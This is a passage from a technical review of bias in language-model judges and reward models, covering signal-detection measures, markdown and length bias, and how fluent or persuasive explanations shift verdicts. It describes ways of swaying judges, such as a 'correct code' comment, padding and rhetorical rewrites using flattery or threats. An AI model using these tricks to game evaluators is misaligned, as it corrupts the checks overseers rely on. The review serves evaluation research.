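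In the theory, each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is right. Right answers give more on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts every answer above a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The decision criterion, c, is the height of the threshold above the midpoint between those averages, so a lower c means a more lenient judge. Both are measured in standard deviations.

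To calculate them, let CRR (correct rejection rate) be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and IRR (incorrect rejection rate) the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Then

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The formulas follow from the picture. The threshold lies z(CRR) above the average wrong answer and z(IRR) above the average right one. Subtracting the second height from the first gives the distance between the two averages. The mean of the two heights is the threshold's height above the midpoint between the averages.

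Here is a constructed example with 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

| | Before the cue | After the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 34 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| CRR | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| IRR | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| c | 0 | −0.43 |

The judge now accepts 14 more of the 100 wrong answers, but accuracy barely changes because it also accepts ten more right answers. Since d′ is almost unchanged, the judge separates right from wrong about as well as before, but it has lowered its threshold for accepting both. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image-reading judges, whose average accuracy fell by less than two points while their rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

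The small loss of accuracy also depends on having equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If nine answers in ten were wrong, as they might be when a model attempts very hard problems, the same change in the judge would lower accuracy from 80% to about 68%. Cai and colleagues prefer to report both CRR and IRR because neither depends on the proportion of right and wrong answers. They also object to reporting only the share of a judge's correct rejections that the cue overturns. That share is 50% both for a judge that goes from 80 correct rejections to 40 and for one that goes from 4 to 2, though the first newly accepts twenty times as many wrong answers.

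Calculating d′ and c assumes that the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. The calculation fails if a judge rejects every wrong answer, because its CRR is then 1 and z(1) is infinite. Small samples make the estimates rough. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of d′ is about 0.2 and that of c is about 0.1, so a modest loss of discriminability in the example could go undetected, but the change in c is too large to dismiss as chance.

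### Why stability is not enough

A judge that gives every text a 7 is useless, but its switch rate, verdict shift and bias score would all be zero. Developers who train or select judges only for stability risk getting a similar judge.

Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates. Invariance is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it, and sensitivity is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should. They prove that a judge can have any combination of the two rates. Their average can't distinguish a judge that never changes its verdict from one that changes it after every edit. The first has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, the second has the reverse, and both average 0.5.

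The size of an edit doesn't show whether it should change the verdict. When a model judges whether a text overclaims, removing "may" from "the method may improve performance" should matter, but rewriting the whole paragraph in a more formal style should not.

Across seven judges, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity only 0.319. Reformatting changed 2.9% of verdicts, which is reassuring. But removing a hedge changed only 21.0%, and extending a claim to a wider population 29.9%, even where human annotators had agreed that the new sentence claimed more. The sensitivity figure may overstate how well the judges detect changes in meaning, because it counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. These judges may therefore seem resistant to style partly because they rarely change their verdicts for any reason. A coarse scale can also make a judge look stable,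 so Chen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by asking every judge for a graded score and applying the cut-offs themselves.

*Judging the Judges* applies the same idea to length. In some of its pairs, one answer is the other with filler added, and the judge should call a tie. In others, one answer is a good answer cut to about 40% of its length, and the judge should prefer the full version. A judge must get both kinds right to show that it responds to completeness and not to word count.

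SciStyleBench, the benchmark of scientific ideas by Ji and colleagues, combines three measures:

- **Style Bias Index (SBI).** For each idea and grading dimension, take the styled version's score minus the plain version's, then subtract the paraphrase's score minus the plain version's. Ignore the sign and average the results. Lower is better.
- **Substance Recognition Rate (SRR).** Take pairs in which one version has better substance, such as a sound idea and the same idea with a logical flaw. SRR is the share of pairs in which the better version scores higher.
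- **Adversarial Win Rate (AWR).** Take pairs of a strong idea in plain language and a weak one in persuasive language. AWR is the share in which the strong idea scores higher.

In the SBI formula, the plain version cancels out, so the index is the average gap between the styled version and the paraphrase. It ignores the sign of the gap, so it doesn't distinguish a judge that rewards hype from one that punishes it. Random variation in the scores also raises it. SRR and AWR count ties as failures, so a judge that always gives the same score gets 0 on both, and a value near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is guessing.

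The results show why the measures should be used together. The first four judges below saw only the idea. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, also saw abstracts from the same field.

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
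| OpenReviewer | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

OpenReviewer never scored the better idea higher, even though it has by far the best SBI of the judges tested. The small Qwen model's scores shift more than twice as much with style as the larger one's, but it recognises substance far more often, so it would be the better choice for picking ideas. Ji and colleagues tested no judges from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the table gives little evidence about the strongest current models.

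These three measures don't capture whether style changes which ideas are selected. A laboratory that funds the top 30 ideas needs to know this, because even a small average change in score can reorder ideas with similar scores. Ji and colleagues found that restyling changed 4.6% of the membership of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30.

### False style effects

Several faults in the materials can produce a style effect where there is none, or distort a real one.

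The most common problem is that a style edit adds content. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with harmless filler, it used phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", each of which adds a claim that the evidence didn't support. In 31 of 46 cases, most of the annotators thought the meaning had changed. Three rounds of better instructions to the model failed to fix this. A program that rejected sentences containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the number to 5 of 46. Even then, one annotator still treated a more precise description as a new claim, while the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that changed length, so their high invariance figure doesn't cover length.

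Unnatural wording is another problem. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, GPT-4o inserted the expressions of confidence and doubt, and people then corrected the ones that read badly. Some are still odd, such as the statement that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. A judge may mark this down because of the awkward English rather than the confidence. Using several phrasings of each cue helps, because an effect that appears with only one of them is probably caused by that phrasing.

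If one kind of answer always appears in the same position, a judge's preference for that position can look like a preference for that kind of answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense partly because the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose A looked perfect. One of the prompts also reversed the meaning of the answer labels, which made every judge seem less consistent than it was. *Judging the Judges* also put every markdown answer first originally, then added the mirrored pairs in a revision.

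Sometimes a text doesn't have the style it is labeled as having. *Judging the Judges* built 50 pairs of answers to test verbosity, but in 16 of them the answer labeled as expanded was shorter than the original. Scoring by label would have counted a preference for the shorter answer in those pairs as a preference for length, so the final analysis uses actual word counts.

The labels used to score a judge may also depend on style. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features of each pair of answers and matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a test set introduced by Zheng and colleagues. In RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the shorter answer was the correct one in 59.7% of pairs, apparently because its builders had overcorrected for length. A judge can score well above chance on such labels by following style, so removing its style bias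 could lower its measured accuracy.

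## Formatting, length and polish

Early studies found that LLM judges reward presentation heavily. Wu and Aji reported in 2023 that longer texts tend to get better ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that judges prioritize style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. Results are more mixed in newer experiments, many of which use matched pairs. Formatting has a large effect on most of the judges tested, but extra length helps an answer with some judges and hurts it with others.

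### Markdown against plain prose

In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten on each of five topics, once in markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. In the bias scores below, 1 means the judge always preferred markdown and −1 means it always preferred prose.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
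|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Maths and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o leaned towards markdown for factual questions and towards prose for creative writing. It looks almost neutral overall only because these preferences cancel out. Each topic score comes from just 20 comparisons, so small differences between them mean little.

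Soumik's first version always put the markdown answer first and reported higher scores, from 0.76 to 0.92. The revised scores average both orders. The size of the drop is surprising, since these judges had shown almost no position bias on pairs of identical answers. Perhaps judges can easily call identical answers a tie, but order still affects close choices between answers that look different. If so, tests that use identical answers will miss some position bias.

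Turning markdown into prose usually changes some of the wording. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to limit this in the pairs of answers used to test reward models. A language model writes an answer in markdown and then removes only the markup. A script checks that no markup is left, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no change in meaning. This isolates the markup, but a bulleted list without its bullets can read like fragments, so the plain version may be worse than prose a person would have written.

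All five of Soumik's judges now have successors, which the experiment doesn't cover.

### Length

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra words add. *Judging the Judges* tested it with 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and a padded version of it. Padding raised the average length from 64 words to 178. Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer version. GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) leaned slightly toward the shorter one, but with so few pairs, both scores are compatible with no preference. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored +0.26.

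All five judges also chose a complete answer over its shortened version in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs. This is good evidence that GPT-4o and Claude detected the missing content, because they had shown no preference for longer answers. A preference for length alone could explain the other three judges' choices.

Reward models differ in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five of them scored a correct solution above an incorrect one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Of these, AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest gap, at 81.2% with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones.

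The evidence on newer judges is harder to interpret. *Reliability without Validity* measured the correlation between length difference and verdict for 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As noted in the previous section, the correlation was below 0.011. The paper suggests that verbosity bias no longer needs much attention under standard pairwise prompts, and contrasts this result with 2023 work in which such effects accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance.

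That conclusion seems too strong. The answers came from MT-Bench and were not matched pairs, so the longer one will often have contained more useful material, and even a good judge should have chosen it somewhat more often. A correlation of almost exactly zero could mean that the judges penalised padding just enough to cancel out that preference, or that the calculation missed something. The experiment also switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show how they behave with reasoning on.

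Verbosity also had a mild effect in a test of pointwise judging, where judges score each answer on its own. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the originals 9.12 on average and the verbose versions 8.78. Most of the other judges also scored the verbose versions slightly lower. But Gao and colleagues had picked the 50 originals because GPT-4o had already scored them highest out of 142, so longer versions had little room to score higher. Their prompt also stressed correctness and relevance. The experiment shows that padding doesn't raise the score of an excellent answer, but not how it affects the score of a mediocre one.

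### Polished research ideas

Markdown and length are crude features compared with the rhetoric of a research proposal. Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR and prepared 15 variants of each:

- three controls, which were the original text, a paraphrase and a plain version
- five changes of style, which made the idea wordier, more visionary or more confident, or stressed its novelty or its applications
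- three changes of substance, which removed its support, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail
- four mixtures, such as a flawed idea in confident language

Four general-purpose judges scored every variant with no background literature, with abstracts from the same field, and with abstracts chosen for the particular idea. Across judges and conditions, the Substance Recognition Rate, which is how often the judges scored the better of two versions higher, averaged 0.504. The Adversarial Win Rate, measured on pairs of a strong idea written plainly and a weak idea written persuasively, averaged 0.554.

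Because ties count as failures, averages near 0.5 don't mean the judges were guessing. The averages also combine very different judges. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the better version between 2% and 30% of the time, depending on the background material, while Qwen3.5-4B did so between 70% and 86% of the time. Without the Llama model, the two averages rise to 0.62 and 0.70. These scores are still poor, given that a judge only had to notice that someone had removed an idea's support or broken its logic.

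Giving the judges relevant literature should have made checking easier. If the persuasion theory applies, this should have reduced the effect of style and increased that of substance. DeepSeek-V3.2's Style Bias Index fell from 0.487 to 0.202 when it received abstracts chosen for each idea. However, its Substance Recognition Rate also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the extra reading seems to have made the judge less responsive to both style and substance. Qwen3.5-4B came closer to the prediction. Its Style Bias Index fell from 0.780 to 0.660, and its Substance Recognition Rate barely changed.

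Ji and colleagues measured changes in the top ranks by ranking all 600 ideas in each style and comparing each list with the plain one. The 15.9% change in the top 30 amounts to about five ideas. Every idea in a list had the same style, so none gained from having a grander introduction than the others. The order must have changed because the restyling helped some ideas more than others, or because of ordinary variation in the scores. The effect could be larger in a real competition, where only some applicants exaggerate.

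One model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the variants, so the results may depend on how it writes visionary or overconfident prose. The benchmark treats an "enriched" idea as better than the plain one because DeepSeek-V3 was told to improve it, and counts any judge that disagrees as wrong. Human reviewers checked whether the restyling preserved the substance, but not whether the enriched ideas were better. Some of the judges' failures may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

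### Programs that do the same thing

Code avoids most of this difficulty, because a program either solves the problem or doesn't. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. They removed all the comments, then made one superficial change at a time, none of which affects what the program does. The judge had to reason step by step and decide whether the program was correct.

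These are GPT-4o's results for Python. The last two columns show discriminability and the decision criterion, calculated from the acceptance rates with the previous section's formulas.

| Change | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.36 | −0.34 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.44 | −0.70 |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 1.29 | −0.37 |
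| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 1.28 | −0.50 |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 1.21 | −0.16 |

Most of the change is in c. d′ stays between 1.20 and 1.44, with a standard error of about 0.14 from 200 right and 200 wrong programs. So GPT-4o separated right programs from wrong ones about equally well in every case, but its willingness to accept either kind changed. For example, two words in a comment made it accept 12 more of every 100 wrong programs.

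The same comment affected Llama-3.1-70B far more. With the comment, the model accepted 83.3% of correct Python programs, up from 49.0%, and 41.9% of incorrect ones, up from 16.5%. Its overall accuracy rose from about 66% to 71% because it had been much too strict without the comment. A developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the comment had helped.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Misleading comments shifted accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 points for the larger Llama model and 11.7 for the 8B version. Programming language made little difference, with an average shift across all cues of 7.4 points in C++ and 8.0 in Python.

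Moon and colleagues then used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge to test how the effects grow. Random one-letter variable names made it slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer. Adding one unused function raised its acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 43.2%, and adding eight raised it to 53.4%. Unused functions add both length and apparent sophistication, so it's unclear which of the two mattered. A single unused function had no consistent effect across the other judges, and made GPT-4o stricter in the table above.

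Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before scoring reduced the average shift for wrong programs from 8.4 points to 4.1, and for right ones from 5.2 to 4.2. It also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to about 67%. The newest judge in the study was Gemini, from 2025, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two CodeLlama models.

### Whether good formatting is a merit

Judges may be right to reward a layout that helps readers. *Judging the Judges* gives some support for this. It found that the preference for markdown was usually strongest in maths, coding and factual questions, where structure is useful, and weakest in creative writing, where bullet points would make a story worse.

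The two human annotators, one of whom was Soumik, preferred markdown in 63% and 50% of the 30 pairs, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of them. Markdown's advantage for readers therefore seems slight, at least on these questions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it in 97% of the same pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 83%.

These gaps may be somewhat too large. On the 30 pairs, Gemini's bias score is 0.94 and Llama's is 0.70, but over all the pairs in both orders the scores are 0.76 and 0.40. The most likely reason is that the judges' figures for the 30 pairs come from runs with the markdown answer always first, while the annotators saw the answers in random order. The annotators also saw real headings and bold type. A model receives only the hash signs and asterisks that produce them, so any benefit it credits to layout is one it has learned to expect readers to get.

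A bigger problem is that the markdown score measures how consistently a judge prefers markdown, not how much accuracy or completeness the judge would give up to get it. The two answers have the same content, so if formatting has any value, a sensible judge could choose the formatted one every time and score 1.00. On a leaderboard, even a slight preference can decide every contest between two equally good models, but it needn't lead a judge to prefer a wrong answer.

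*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, splits an answer's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. A judge that picks a longer answer for its information may be serving the user well. Soumik meant the padded answers to add no new facts, so the preferences of the Gemini and Llama judges are harder to defend.

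The defence is weakest when presentation can't affect the right verdict, such as when a judge is deciding whether a program works. In the code study by Moon and colleagues, random variable names made the judges more likely to accept programs in 80% of the cases tested, even though the names almost certainly made the programs harder for people to read.

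## Fluent reasoning and plausible explanations

A code comment that reads "correct code" gives a judge no reason to accept the program, but an explanation of why an answer is right can be real evidence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked when Toyota first came to the United States. The model answered 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957 for the first import. The right answer is 1957, so the reasoning held a useful clue. In other cases, a model's reasoning may only make a wrong answer sound right.

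How much an explanation should count depends on how often right and wrong answers come with one like it:

odds after reading = odds before × P(explanation | right answer) / P(explanation | wrong answer)

If a model explains its wrong answers as convincingly as its right ones, the fraction is 1, and a judge that can't check the details should ignore the explanation. A judge that can check them should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which would raise d′, the measure of how well the judge tells right from wrong. An explanation that only impresses the judge would instead lower c, the judge's threshold for accepting any answer.

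An explanation adds claims to a text, so it changes the substance as well as the style. Experiments with explanations therefore can't isolate the effect of style, but they can test whether a judge examines the reasons it receives.

### Answers with and without their reasoning

Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Only 23.2% of its answers were correct. Each judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without any reasoning of its own.

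When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, seeing the reasoning raised the wrong answers it accepted from 38.2% to 65.8% of all 500 answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 22.0% to 5.8%. Tu and colleagues define these figures as shares of the wrong answers alone, but that doesn't match their totals. Without the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all answers, which is exactly the 38.2% plus the 19.6% that were right and accepted. The table gives the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, along with d′ and c calculated from those rates. Each cell gives the value without the reasoning, then with it.

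| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% → 85.7% | 84.5% → 95.7% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.1% → 74.5% | 94.0% → 94.0% | 1.35 → 0.89 | −0.88 → −1.11 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19.3% → 57.0% | 75.0% → 85.3% | 1.54 → 0.87 | 0.10 → −0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% → 28.6% | 88.8% → 82.8% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1% → 23.4% | 91.4% → 75.0% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.03 |
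| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% → 7.6% | 90.5% → 56.0% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

The first three judges, which Tu and colleagues class as weak, accepted far more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to name the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. Its reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, then continued coherently to the wrong name. Tu and colleagues think such reasoning misleads weak judges because it stays consistent after an early mistake.

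They also conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. Their figures support this less well than it seems. With the reasoning, Claude rejected more wrong answers, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from nine in ten to little more than half. None of the three strong judges had a higher d′ with the reasoning than without it. The judges mostly became stricter, which raised Claude's accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0% only because three quarters of the answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%.

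On these questions, the clearest difference between weak and strong judges is that the reasoning made the weak ones more lenient and the strong ones stricter. There were only 116 right answers, so most of the changes in d′ could be due to chance, though GLM4-Z1-32B's fall is probably too large for that. Some of Claude's strictness may be reasonable, because Qwen3-8B's reasoning is full of phrases such as "I think" and "let me make sure", and a judge that is allowed to say "certain" only when it is sure has some reason not to say it after reading them.

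A high proportion of right answers can also make a weak judge look better than it is. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 94% of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept 99% of all the answers, which raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. When Tu and colleagues used 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder maths problems, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 80.0% to 56.4%, because the model accepted 87% of the wrong answers instead of 34%.

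### Reasoning from a stronger model

Strong judges did much worse when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4% of the Natural Questions right. Seeing its reasoning raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers from 17% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 63%. Both judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just lowering their threshold for acceptance. Their d′, which measures this ability, fell from 2.50 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 2.59 to 0.42 for Claude. Claude also accepted fewer right answers when it saw the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning raised its acceptance of wrong ones from 18% to 94%.

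Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is so plausible and well organised that it hides the errors. GPT-4o rejected 83% of the wrong answers when it saw them without the reasoning, so the answers themselves weren't especially hard to judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Variation in Verification* (2025), where 14 open models and GPT-4o both solved problems and checked solutions. Checkers rejected wrong solutions less often when stronger models had written them, but accepted right solutions only slightly more often. The checkers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the difficulty isn't limited to judges that answer at once.

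DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning was more helpful on the school maths problems, where it raised Claude's acceptance of right answers from 57% to 88%. That set had only 22 wrong answers, too few to show how the reasoning affected Claude's acceptance of wrong answers. The reasoning may have helped more on maths because a judge can check the steps of a calculation on the page, whereas it can check a claim about a music video only against what it already knows.

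Even in maths, judges are unreliable at finding errors. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. When GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini judged whole altered solutions, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of cases but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. Claude similarly rejected right answers once it saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

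The same judges scored reasoning with missing steps far too highly. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4. They suggest that the judges mistake surface coherence for completeness. However, some of the deleted steps may have been unnecessary, and the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges.

### Disrupting fluency and facts separately

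Tu and colleagues also tested which feature of the reasoning matters. They disrupted its fluency by inserting a few true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made it less factual by making these statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers again came from Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, and 44.8% were right.

Putting the true statements at the start of the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Llama-3.1-8B still accepted 92.8% of the answers, down from 97.2%. The statements had less effect at the end, where GPT-4o's rate was 39.2%.

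Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more false statements didn't consistently lower it more. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers when one statement was false and 23.4% in the version with the most false statements. A judge that was adding up errors in the reasoning should have accepted fewer answers as the number of false statements rose.

Tu and colleagues infer that natural fluency helps to mislead judges, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. Each inserted sentence reads smoothly, so the insertions disrupt the reasoning's relevance and coherence. A paragraph about the solar system in the middle of reasoning about a song may also suggest that the model has malfunctioned, which is a fair reason to doubt its answer. Because Tu and colleagues report only overall acceptance here, the results don't show how much better the judges became at rejecting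 wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones.

### Explanations a judge can check against an image

Cai and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, with newer judges and better controls. In their benchmark, JUPE, a judge decides whether an answer to a question about an image is correct. The image, question and answer stay fixed while the explanation changes. The main set has 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong.

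In one example, a chart shows the GDP per person of several countries, and the question asks which ended second lowest. The judge might see only the answer, Ethiopia, or also one of five texts:

- a plain explanation, written afterwards, that describes where the countries' lines end
- the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini produced along with the answer
- a persuasive rewrite, which in this example appeals to a standard "everyone would agree on"
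- a vacuous text about "key visual elements" that mentions neither Ethiopia nor GDP
- a mismatched explanation, taken from a question about a different chart

The persuasive rewrites used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats, expert endorsement and time pressure. The 14 judges included six commercial models from Google and OpenAI and eight open ones from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families. None came from Anthropic. These are the averages over all 14, with changes in c and d′ measured against judging without an explanation:

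| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

With all three plausible kinds of explanation, the judges rejected wrong answers less often, by the 12.5 to 13.8 points mentioned earlier, and rejected right answers less often by nearly as much. They therefore became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in how well they told right from wrong. The 95% intervals for the changes in d′ all include zero, but they are wide. The interval for plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest gain or loss is possible.

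Plausible explanations changed even confident verdicts. The judges chose among four labels, and when they had labeled an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, adding a plausible explanation led them to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time. Some of these reversals are ordinary inconsistency, since the judges also accepted 10% of these answers when the explanation was vacuous.

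The persuasive techniques added nothing on average. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, and these ratings didn't correlate with how far the technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, rated highest for rhetoric, lowered it by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4. But because the rewriting instructions kept the original evidence in every persuasive version, the result shows only that rhetoric doesn't make a supported answer more convincing to these judges. Rhetoric might still have an effect when an answer has no support.

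The effect on easy questions was roughly half that on the main set, as persuasion theory would predict for questions that are easier to check. Cai and colleagues made up wrong answers to 70 questions that nearly every model they had tried could solve. The judges answered these questions correctly 93.2% of the time, and persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected the wrong answers from about 84% to 77%. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which solved every question itself, rejected 6.2 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers when the explanations were persuasive.

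The effect also depended on the format. Cai and colleagues converted the verdicts of six open judges to a scale from 0 to 100. Explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 14 points, or by 20 to 23 points when the researchers merged the explanation and the answer into one response. This is worrying because models normally present their answers in this merged form. Having the judges reason step by step first reduced the effect of plain explanations only slightly, from 14.1 points to 11.5.

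### The judges that resisted

Two judges rejected more wrong answers when they were given a plausible explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without one and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one, depending on the kind of explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% without one and between 34.4% and 39.3% with one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter whenever any text accompanied the answer. Its threshold, c, rose by 0.11 or 0.12 for plain, step-by-step, persuasive and vacuous explanations alike, so the support they offered made no difference. It also reacted less to mismatched explanations than any other judge. Some of its resistance may come from extra reasoning, because Cai and colleagues set each model to the lowest level of reasoning its interface allows, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for the GPT models.

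GPT-5.6 Luna had no such advantage. Its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain explanations, 0.22 with step-by-step ones and 0.36 with persuasive ones, so it became better at telling right answers from wrong. A judge that checked the explanations should improve in this way, but Luna's d′ also rose by 0.29 with the vacuous text, which contains nothing to check. Some of the gain must therefore have another cause. It may be chance, since each figure comes from a single judge and 180 answers.

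A second test, with 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs, suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance is more dependable than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Plain explanations lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection of wrong answers only from 92.5% to 90.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient, like most of the other judges: its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8%, and its rejection of right answers fell from 14.2% to 7.5%.

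On the main set, the open judges lost about 20 points on average, while the four remaining commercial judges lost between 4 and 13. Stronger judges were generally less affected here too, though the results are only loosely comparable with those of Tu and colleagues. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations for JUPE's main set, and the average was nearly the same when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them instead. Grok 4.6 wrote the explanations for the photographs, but the questions were also different, so the results don't isolate the effect of a stronger writer. They also don't show whether a stronger writer could mislead Gemini 3.1 Pro, as DeepSeek-V3.1 misled Claude Sonnet 4.5.

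### Support or ornament

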